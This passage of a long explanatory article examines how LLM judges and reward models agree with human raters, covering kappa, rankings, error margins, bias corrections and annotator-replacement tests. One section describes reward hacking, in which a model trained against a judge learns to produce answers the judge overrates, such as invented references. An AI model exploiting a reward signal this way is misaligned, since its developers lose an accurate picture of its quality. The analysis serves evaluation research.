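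The last column is calculated from the other two. Chance agreement was much higher in the debates, probably because DeepSeek-v3 usually kept to its position and most replies got the same label. That explains part of the gap in raw agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was also highest in the debates, so GPT-4o was still better at this task.

The judge agreed with people most often on the debates and least often on the false beliefs, even though the debates concern controversial questions and the false beliefs concern facts. Hong and colleagues attribute this to how openly the assistant took a side. People can disagree about whether hydroelectricity is good for the environment and still agree that a reply defends it. But a reply to a false belief may correct it only indirectly, and then the judge has to decide whether a hint counts as a correction.

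The judge and the raters can still agree on a controversial topic, depending on the question they have to answer. The "contested questions" in the invented test are hard because the raters have to choose the better answer, and their choice may depend on their own views. If they only had to identify which side each answer took, agreement would probably be much higher.

If each setting contributed the same number of judgments, GPT-4o's overall alignment figure would be 88.6%. If 70% of the judgments came from debates and the rest were split equally among the other settings, the figure would be 94.0%, although the judge would still disagree with people on almost a fifth of the false presuppositions.

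### From 66% to 96% in healthcare

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Thirteen reported raw agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. The studies used different judges, labels and experts, so the range doesn't measure how much one judge varies.

Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. GPT-5.2 reached 66% agreement when it had to decide whether a medical term was a correct match for another, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. With four possible labels, a match by chance is less likely than with two. A judge of mental-health counselling reached 73%. Checking individual statements in accounts of hospital stays produced 89% agreement over 13,290 statements, and a panel of four models reached 96% on multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines.

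One comparison in the review uses the same judge throughout. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. An average over both sets would depend mostly on how many altered concepts the researchers included.

In another study in the review, the judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority on only 51%. If both figures cover the same items, the judge agreed with at least one expert but not with a majority on 32% of them. The experts must have disagreed with one another on all of those items, so the 51% partly reflects disagreement among the experts.

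### A weak judge or a real disagreement?

Suppose that in the invented test, two mathematicians would agree on 98% of the mathematics pairs, while two ordinary raters would agree on only 56% of the contested ones. By the formula given earlier, the best possible judge would agree with individual raters on between 56% and 67% of the contested questions. The judge's 55% is just below that range. Its 80% in mathematics is much further below what is possible, so the mathematics score is stronger evidence that the judge is weak, even though it is the higher of the two.

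A low score is easiest to interpret when someone can verify the answer. A program checks whether responses follow RewardBench 2's precise instructions, and the researchers also made sure that following an instruction hadn't made a response worse in other ways. This leaves little room for taste, so a judge that scores 37% is missing what the user asked for. In mathematics, Gemini scored 89.8% on the same items as QRM-Gemma, which suggests that bad labels aren't the main reason QRM-Gemma scored 70.0%.

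On prompts that require expertise, the human label can be wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* analyzes HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the same responses from 0 to 4. Their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of the responses, and their correctness ratings differed by that much on 42%, even though correctness sounds much more objective. Some raters may have lacked the knowledge or time to check an answer, and others may have disagreed about how serious an error was. When a judge disagrees with such labels, an evaluator needs an expert or a verified answer to find out which is right.

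Raters disagree when values are contested, and more expertise may not resolve that disagreement. In MultiPref, a dataset of repeated comparisons, raters took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs when asked which response was better overall. On harmlessness, all the raters gave consistent answers for 87% of the pairs, though this figure may partly reflect pairs where nobody saw a difference, since the scale had a neutral option. A judge's low score on overall preference therefore at least partly reflects disagreement among the raters, but a judge that picks the less popular answer most of the time is still performing poorly.

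Prompts with more than one good answer can also lower agreement even when the judge isn't at fault, because a forced choice between two equally good poems is partly arbitrary. RewardBench 2's ties questions avoid this problem, so a low score on them indicates a weak judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 67.4% on ties and 96.6% on focus.

Several of these causes can affect the same harm category, and some categories are also unusually sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions, as the copyright requests in HarmBench were. The most direct way to tell the causes apart is to compare the judge with people on each prompt type separately. If qualified raters mostly agree with each other but the judge often disagrees with them, that suggests the problem is with the judge. If the raters are divided, the score alone is weak evidence of the cause.

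### Is the average right if the test matches real use?

Evaluators can reasonably object that a rare prompt type deserves a small weight. If 60% of real prompts are casual chat and 5% are contested questions, a test set with the same proportions correctly predicts how often the judge will disagree with people in actual use. Weighting every category equally would exaggerate a problem that few users encounter.

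The item-weighted figure is the right one to use under three conditions: the proportions of prompt types must match actual use and stay roughly the same, all errors must matter about equally, and the decision must concern all prompts together. A company choosing one judge for a general chat service might approximately meet all three. It would then need the item-weighted figure, because the category-weighted mean could lead it to choose a judge that makes more errors.

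The third condition fails for anyone whose prompts differ from the overall mix. A tutoring company with 90% mathematics and 10% casual chat would get 81.7% agreement from the invented judge, not 92.7%. The condition also fails if a developer can send different prompts to different judges. The developer could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for mathematics and one of the other systems for safety, but needs the scores by prompt type to choose them.

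The second condition fails when some prompts are rare but high-stakes. Suppose a service uses a judge to choose between two replies, and 100 of its 10,000 prompts come from people in a medical or mental-health crisis.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 9,900 ordinary prompts | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement on 100 crisis prompts | 60% | 95% |
| Errors on ordinary prompts | 693 | 792 |
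| Errors on crisis prompts | 40 | 5 |
| Headline | 92.7% | 92.0% |

If the labels are right, each disagreement is an error. Judge A has the higher overall figure because it makes 99 fewer errors on ordinary prompts, but it makes 35 more on crisis prompts. Judge B is the better choice if a crisis error does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one (99 ÷ 35). That is almost certainly true for any service, because choosing a slightly duller reply to a casual question does little harm, while choosing the wrong reply for someone who has taken an overdose could contribute to a death.

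The evaluator could make the average reflect how serious errors are by multiplying each type's error rate by its share of prompts and by the seriousness of an error. But people could reasonably rate a crisis error as ten or a thousand times as serious as an ordinary one, and the result would depend heavily on that choice. As with the harmless rate, it may be simpler to set a minimum score for crisis prompts.

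Matching the test set to real use also makes rare prompts hard to measure. A test set of 500 prompts in the same proportions would contain about five crisis prompts, so a single error would change the crisis score by about 20 percentage points. The evaluator can test the judge on several hundred extra crisis prompts, report that result separately, and still weight crisis prompts at 1% in the headline figure.

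## What does a high figure predict about model rankings and about trained models?

A judge that agrees with people on only 65% of single comparisons can still rank models in the right order, because ranking averages the judge's errors over many prompts. Training on a judge's scores, however, moves a model towards the answers that the judge overrates, so it can make the model worse even if the judge agrees with people on 95% of comparisons.

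### How a mediocre judge gets the order right

Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of prompts. A judge agrees with people 65% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with which model wrote the answer. It picks A on 65% of the prompts where people prefer A and on 35% of the rest:

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53.

A still wins, but its win rate is 53% instead of 60%. In general, a judge with agreement rate *a* multiplies the gap between the two models' win rates by 2*a* − 1. Here that factor is 0.3, so a gap of 20 points (60 to 40) shrinks to 6 (53 to 47).

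On a short test, chance can easily hide a gap of 6 points. The table shows how often this judge would put A first.

| People prefer A on | Judge prefers A on | Right order with 500 prompts | Right order with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of prompts | 53% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 55% of prompts | 51.5% | 75% | 91% |
| 52% of prompts | 50.6% | 61% | 70% |

For the closest pair of models, the judge would need about 50,000 prompts to reach 99.6%.

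With one human vote per prompt, about 43 prompts would be enough to rank the 60–40 pair correctly 91% of the time. One human vote is therefore as informative as 11 or 12 of this judge's verdicts. Using the judge can still save time when an expert needs more than an hour for each comparison, as in GDPval.

### When the errors favour one model

The judge makes 35 errors per 100 prompts. If the errors are unrelated to the model, 21 fall on prompts where people preferred A and 14 on prompts where they preferred B, so A drops from 60 wins to 53. If 25 errors go against A and 10 against B, agreement is still 65%, but A has only 45 wins and the judge ranks B first. With the same total, 23 errors against A are enough to put B first, two more than in the first case. A slight preference for B's style could easily cause those two extra errors.

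Adding prompts makes this judge more likely to name the wrong winner. If it gives A, the better model, 45% of the wins on average, it names the wrong winner about 99% of the time with 500 prompts and practically always with 2,000.

A very high agreement rate limits how much a judge's errors can change a ranking. If people prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 prompts, a judge that agrees with them on more than 90% of those prompts can't reverse the result, because that would take more than 10 errors. But six errors could reverse a 55–45 result, so even 94% agreement doesn't guarantee the right ranking when two models are close.

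### Accuracy below 70% and correlations above 0.9

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of agreement on the same data in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) include Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 models. The researchers calculated how often each judge or reward model matched a visitor's vote, excluding ties, and then compared its ranking of the 20 models with the ranking from the votes.

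They report two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's tau. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions in the two rankings. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. Twenty models form 190 pairs.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on single comparisons | Spearman correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
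| Ensemble of judges, Arena-Hard prompt | 68.6% | 0.965 | 178 of 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 0.967 | 179 of 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.853 | 163 of 190 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.761 | 149 of 190 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.335 | 123 of 190 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.955 | 175 of 190 |

The original table multiplies the correlations by 100, so in the ensemble's row, the accuracy of 68.59 is a percentage, but the Spearman figure of 96.54 is a correlation of 0.9654.

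The last two rows show how much the kind of error matters. NaiveVerbosityModel seems to only prefer the longer answer, since it matched people just 6.1% of the time when they chose the shorter one. It beats the Skywork model by three points on single comparisons but does far worse at ranking. Its errors always favour models that write at length, while the Skywork model's seem to be spread much more evenly.

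Changing the wording of the judge's prompt had a similar effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two points less accurate with AlpacaEval's prompt than with Arena-Hard's, but it put 16 more pairs of models in the wrong order.

### Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and their reference ranking

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are automatic benchmarks that became popular largely because their rankings resemble Chatbot Arena's. Both give each model a win rate against a fixed reference model. Each benchmark's developers correlate its ranking with Chatbot Arena's, using the models that appear on both. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues reported that adjusting for answer length raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The 2024 paper on Arena-Hard gives the benchmark's correlation as "98.6%".

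A correlation this high still allows many ranking errors. If a ranking of 20 models swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model is in the wrong position, including the best one, but the Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is still 0.985. The correlation stays high because the ranking still separates strong models from weak ones, which is easy when the models vary widely. A developer choosing between the top two models learns very little from such a correlation.

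The reference ranking is also imperfect, because visitors may be rewarding length and formatting as well as content. NaiveVerbosityModel's accuracy implies that the longer answer won about 60% of the decided votes in PPE. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced "style control", a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. When Frick and colleagues used the adjusted scores, accuracy on human votes predicted the trained models' performance slightly less well, while accuracy on verifiably correct answers predicted it as well as before.

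Developers may also have chosen which results the public saw. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could test many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a 10-point margin of error, as in an Arena experiment described below, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. A benchmark that reproduced the published ranking perfectly would also reproduce that error.

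Even without these problems, votes measure which answer visitors prefer, not which one is correct. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which the cheaper judges Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with Arena voters more closely than two larger Anthropic models did.

### Rankings of nine systems

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tests five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons among nine systems. Two judges had a tau of 0.889 with the human ranking, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. This means they put 34, 30 and 21 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking, while guessing would average 18. A majority vote of all five judges got 32 pairs right, fewer than either of the two best judges alone.

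The judge with 21 correct pairs may not have a strong bias, because every judge's result fell within the range that random errors could produce at the same agreement rate. With only nine systems, a ranking can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. To find out, a researcher has to check whether the errors in the individual verdicts favour particular systems or developers.

Rankings don't always depend this much on the judge. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model from ByteDance's Doubao family scored the same 1,300 samples, and the Spearman correlation between any two of their rankings was at least 0.847. This compares the judges with one another, not with people.

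### Averages don't always rescue the ratings

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) gives a less encouraging example of averaging. In the study, 151 people and three language models rated how 25 models behave on five traits, including caution and verbosity. Because the ratings describe behavior, they don't show which responses people prefer.

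People agreed only modestly with one another on single responses, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. After averaging by model, human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 across the five traits, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. These human-judge correlations are far below those in PPE.

One reason is that the human averages are noisy. They are based on a median of 37 ratings each, and Contreras estimated their reliability at between 0.31 and 0.62 by repeatedly splitting the ratings in half. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability gives a rough estimate of what it would be with unlimited human ratings. The result is about 0.45 for deference and between 0.78 and 0.95 for the other four traits. More ratings would probably close most of the gap for those four, but the judges and the raters may well mean different things by deference.

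### Nine reward models and the assistants they trained

Developers use a judge's scores to improve a model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Frick and colleagues tested whether PPE predicts the result of training. They used direct preference optimization, a simpler method that learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from the ranking. They put the nine resulting assistants on Chatbot Arena for six days in September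 2024, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE votes | Spearman correlation on PPE | Arena score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.932 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.905 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.761 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.690 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.892 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.881 | 1176 |
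| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.955 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.764 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.860 | 1172 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Among the measures based on human votes, accuracy was the best predictor of the Arena score, and the rank correlations predicted almost nothing. Calculated from the table, the correlation with the Arena score is about 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for Spearman. With only nine reward models, the true value for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The Gemma-based Skywork model is the clearest example of a high rank correlation failing to predict the Arena score. It ranked other developers' models most accurately of the nine, but the assistant trained with it was one of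 the weakest.

Frick and colleagues suggest that rank correlations are too coarse, because they combine many verdicts into a single position for each model. In an extreme case, a judge could recognise which model wrote each answer and always pick the stronger model's. It would rank every pair of models correctly, but it could only guess when choosing among 16 answers from the same model, as it has to do in training.

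A reward model's weakest area also seems to matter more than its average. Accuracy predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.80, when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model did worst. They think the model being trained can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results for these nine reward models.

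### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in both uses. For best-of-N selection, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on those benchmarks. The factuality category was the best single predictor.

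The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models. A very low RewardBench 2 score roughly predicted a poor result, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good assistants.

Some high-scoring reward models did badly when used to train an assistant. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the assistant, or was trained on different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the method behind a successful reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

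These results mostly measure how well the assistants perform on other benchmarks. PPE's experiment measured what people preferred, so the two studies can give different results for the same reward model and both be correct.

### Can a perfectly accurate reward model be a bad teacher?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a four-step mathematical explanation for part of this.

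1. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and 0.
2. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a model writes the good answer with probability *p* and the bad one otherwise. The signal for making the good answer more likely is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in scores, so it is 50 times weaker with 0.51 and 0.49 than with 1 and 0.
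3. If the scores barely vary among the answers a model is likely to write, training is slow. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold.
4. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and as little variance as one likes. Within a limited training time, it can therefore produce a worse assistant than a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more.

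The developer could multiply all the scores by 50, which works if the reward model squeezes its scores together evenly, but not if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the assistant is likely to write and uses most of its range for answers the assistant almost never writes, such as gibberish. The same reward model may therefore suit one assistant and not another.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth, so "accuracy" means agreement with ArmoRM, not people. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built another by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale.

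| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved Pythia significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers included an artificially squeezed model, and they note that the relationship can differ for other reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a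 correlation of 0.94.

High variance without accuracy isn't enough either. In a test of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model. The assistants trained with it gained the most by its own scores, but not by ArmoRM's.

The proof shows that accuracy alone can't identify a good reward model for reinforcement learning, but not how often accurate reward models fail for this reason in practice. The experiments used assistants of at most about 3 billion parameters. The problem doesn't arise in best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer. This fits the strong best-of-N correlation in RewardBench 2.

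### Why agreement falls when a model trains against the judge

The table above also shows that a reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it scores. The reward model trained only on the standard dataset was right 76.2% of the time on similar data but 58.7% of the time on answers from the model it had to train. Training then shifts those answers further toward higher scores, whether or not the reward model is reliable on the new answers.

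Suppose one answer in 200 contains invented references, and a judge always picks such an answer over an ordinary one, while people never do. On pairs of ordinary answers, the judge agrees with people 96% of the time. Only about 1% of random pairs include an answer with invented references, so the judge's overall agreement is still 95%.

Best-of-N selection hits the blind spot more often as N grows. An answer with invented references is selected whenever at least one is present, and the chance of that is 7.7% with 16 answers per prompt and 63% with 200. Reinforcement learning has a stronger effect, because each time such an answer gets a high score, the model becomes more likely to write another.

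If the trained model invents references in half its answers, half of all random pairs will contain one answer with invented references and one without, and the judge will be wrong on all of those pairs. Even if it still agrees with people on 96% of the other pairs, its overall agreement falls from 95% to 48%. The judge hasn't changed, and the 95% was correct for the old answers.

Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization, and both training studies found signs of it. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 programs for the same coding task, many of the models chose worse programs once there were enough candidates. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on an imperfect reward model could at first work better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. With longer training, ArmoRM's scores for the answers levelled off sooner and sometimes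 fell. Reward models that were accurate on the standard dataset but not on Pythia's own answers were especially prone to this.

Developers commonly limit the problem by training for only a few passes and by subtracting a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model's answers closer to those used to test the judge, but it also limits how much the model can improve. In the Pythia experiments, models trained with more accurate reward models typically reached the same quality while moving less from their starting point.

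## What has to be reported with the percentage?

A reader needs eight facts to interpret a percentage like this, and each one rules out a different mistake.

| What to report | The mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| The quantity | Reading a judge's agreement rate as a measure of how good a model's answers are |
| The reference label | Comparing a score against unanimous votes with a score against single raters |
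| The rater pool and its own agreement | Assuming that a developer's staff speak for the public, or blaming the judge when people disagree |
| Tie handling, with the share of pairs left out | Reading a score on the easier pairs as a score on all of them |
| The judge and its exact prompt | Crediting a model with a change that came from the judge's wording |
| The source of the pairs | Expecting a score on obvious contrasts to hold for close ones |
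| Scores by prompt type | Missing a type on which the judge does no better than guessing |
| Error margins | Treating a difference that chance could produce as real |

A description of the reference label has to include the question that raters answered, because it can change how judges rank. In a toxicity task that Guerdan and colleagues studied, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges when raters could mark every reasonable label, and second worst when raters had to choose one.

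Rao and Callison-Burch want researchers to publish the share of ties, refusals and unusable outputs as a separate result. A change in that share is often the first sign that a judge's prompt has become unstable or that the inputs have changed. If every item in a category has the same label, they advise giving the counts and marking the coefficient "NA" instead of omitting the category without saying so.

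### How wide is the margin?

A different sample of prompts would have given a slightly different percentage. If the items are independent, the usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For 55% agreement on 50 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 50) = 0.138, or about 14 points. The judge's true rate could plausibly be between 41% and 69%. It would take about 380 items to show that 55% is better than guessing.

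In the invented test whose headline figure is 92.7%, the margin of error is 1.1 points for all 2,000 pairs but 9.8 points for the 100 contested questions. A separate margin therefore has to be reported for each prompt type.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. A judge that is right on 50 of 50 items would get a margin of zero. A common fix is to add two successes and two failures before calculating, which gives 52 out of 54 and an interval from about 91% to 100%. The same problem and fix apply to a model with no harmful responses in a test of 50.

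Comparing two judges on the same items requires a different calculation. Suppose one judge is right on 460 of 500 pairs (92%) and another on 450 (90%). If only the first is right on 12 pairs and only the second on 2, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 1.5 points, so it is probably real. If the counts are instead 40 and 30, the difference is still 2 points but the margin is 3.3. The percentages are 92% and 90% in both cases, so they can't show which one applies.

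### Five ratings of one prompt are not five items

Suppose five people rate each of 100 prompts, and a judge matches 80% of the 500 ratings. Using *n* = 500 in the formula gives a margin of 3.5 points. That is too small, because a judge that picks the unpopular answer to a prompt will probably miss most of that prompt's five ratings.

If each prompt gets *m* ratings, the equivalent number of independent ratings is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between matches on the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 500 ratings of these 100 prompts are equivalent to 167 independent ratings, and the margin is 6.1 points. At that correlation, adding more raters could never raise the equivalent number above 200.

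The problem also arises when one question produces several pairs, as in SeaBench, where 600 votes per language came from 100 questions. Repeated runs of a judge and translations of one response aren't independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a single mistake by a judge can affect its verdicts on several criteria for the same response.

A recommended way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the percentage is to resample whole prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's ratings together and recalculates the percentage. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a version that also redraws the raters within each prompt, so the interval also accounts for the chance that different people could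 have answered.

### Correcting a harmful-response rate

More data reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a judge flags 6% of a model's responses as harmful. Its sensitivity is another name for its recall on harmful responses, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it doesn't flag. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

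flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

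With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate of harmful responses is 0.04 ÷ 0.58, or 6.9%. With a specificity of 0.95, it is 0.01 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8%, because the judge flagged 6% of responses and would have flagged 5% even if none were harmful. A reported harmless rate of 94% could therefore mean a true rate of 93.1% or 98.2%, depending on whether the specificity is 0.98 or 0.95. If the specificity were below 0.94, the formula would give a negative rate, which would suggest that the estimates don't fit the data.

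The formula also works for win rates. The earlier judge, which agreed with people 65% of the time, turned a 60% win rate into 53%. The formula recovers the 60%: (0.53 + 0.65 − 1) ÷ 0.30 = 0.60.

### What labels does the correction need?

People have to label responses that the judge also grades, including enough harmful ones to estimate sensitivity and enough harmless ones to estimate specificity. Labelling only the responses the judge flagged isn't enough, because that leaves out the harmful ones it missed.

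Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin that includes the uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 responses, and people label 100 harmful and 200 harmless ones. Without the small-sample adjustments, the corrected rate is 6.9% with a margin of 3.8 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and dividing the rest according to the judge's error rates on those. In this example, that would mean labeling three or four harmless responses for every harmful one.

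The team could also ignore the judge and have people label 300 random responses. If 6.9% were harmful, the margin would be 2.9 points, smaller than the margin with the correction. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data, none, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct human evaluation with the same number of labels. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to do better, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case.

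The correction reduced the average bias in all six models' Chatbot Arena win rates when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

### When does the correction fail?

The correction is useful mainly because a team could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for later models. This works even if the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled set and the new test, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to stay the same. They may change if one model's harmful responses are subtler than another's.

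*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether their answers were correct. The true accuracy was known, so Fiedler could check each method against it.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
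| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with shared error rates made it much worse, and the resulting interval wrongly implied that Gemma was almost certainly the weaker model. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. In mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models were not clearly different, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

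PPI++ starts with the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other answers. It gives a poor judge little weight, which is probably why it did better here, although it still overstated Gemma's lead. The labelled sample has to come from the model under test. Lee and colleagues also show that the basic version of this method is biased if the true rate in the labelled sample differs from that in the test. With either method, a team needs some labels for each new model, at least to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

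Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and the denominator for each model, with intervals. If these figures are poor, researchers should weaken their claim rather than choose the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that answers this question with a yes or no. The test requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

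1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Find the percentage of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the percentage on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Items with equal shares count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, *ε*, from the person's percentage, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's percentage is significantly higher than the result.
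4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. With three people, it has to beat two.

The allowance, *ε*, can decide the result. Suppose the judge matches the others better than one person does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 12 and equally well on 68. The judge then gets 88% and the person 80%. With no allowance, this lead isn't significant (*p* is about 0.08), but with an *ε* of 0.1 it clearly is. A judge with 85% against a person's 88% would lose with an *ε* of 0.1 and win with 0.2. A report that a judge "passed" should therefore give *ε*.

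Calderon and colleagues found at least one model that passed with at least one type of prompt on nine of ten datasets, but this is a generous way to count because they had six models and four types of prompt to choose from. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 18 models and 20 datasets, and only 35.3% of the 201 combinations passed with the default prompt. The pass rate rose to 47.3% when they used the best of five prompting techniques for each judge, though some of the increase may come from having five attempts instead of one.

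Omar and colleagues developed their version because the original test requires the same people to label every item, and 11 of their datasets didn't meet that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws several human labels per item, typically three, and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.50 could fall to 0.45. They advise against using the test if the human alpha is below 0.2, because the people then agree too little for there to be a consensus the judge could preserve.

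A pass means the judge is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of that rater pool. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group within the pool, and suggest testing such groups separately.

### More items or more raters?

Both tests need several labels per item, which leaves less money for other items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, then simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another with added noise. For each measure, they looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two models apart.

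The table shows the results for two measures. Accuracy compares majority votes, while total variation compares the full spread of answers.

| Human labels | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
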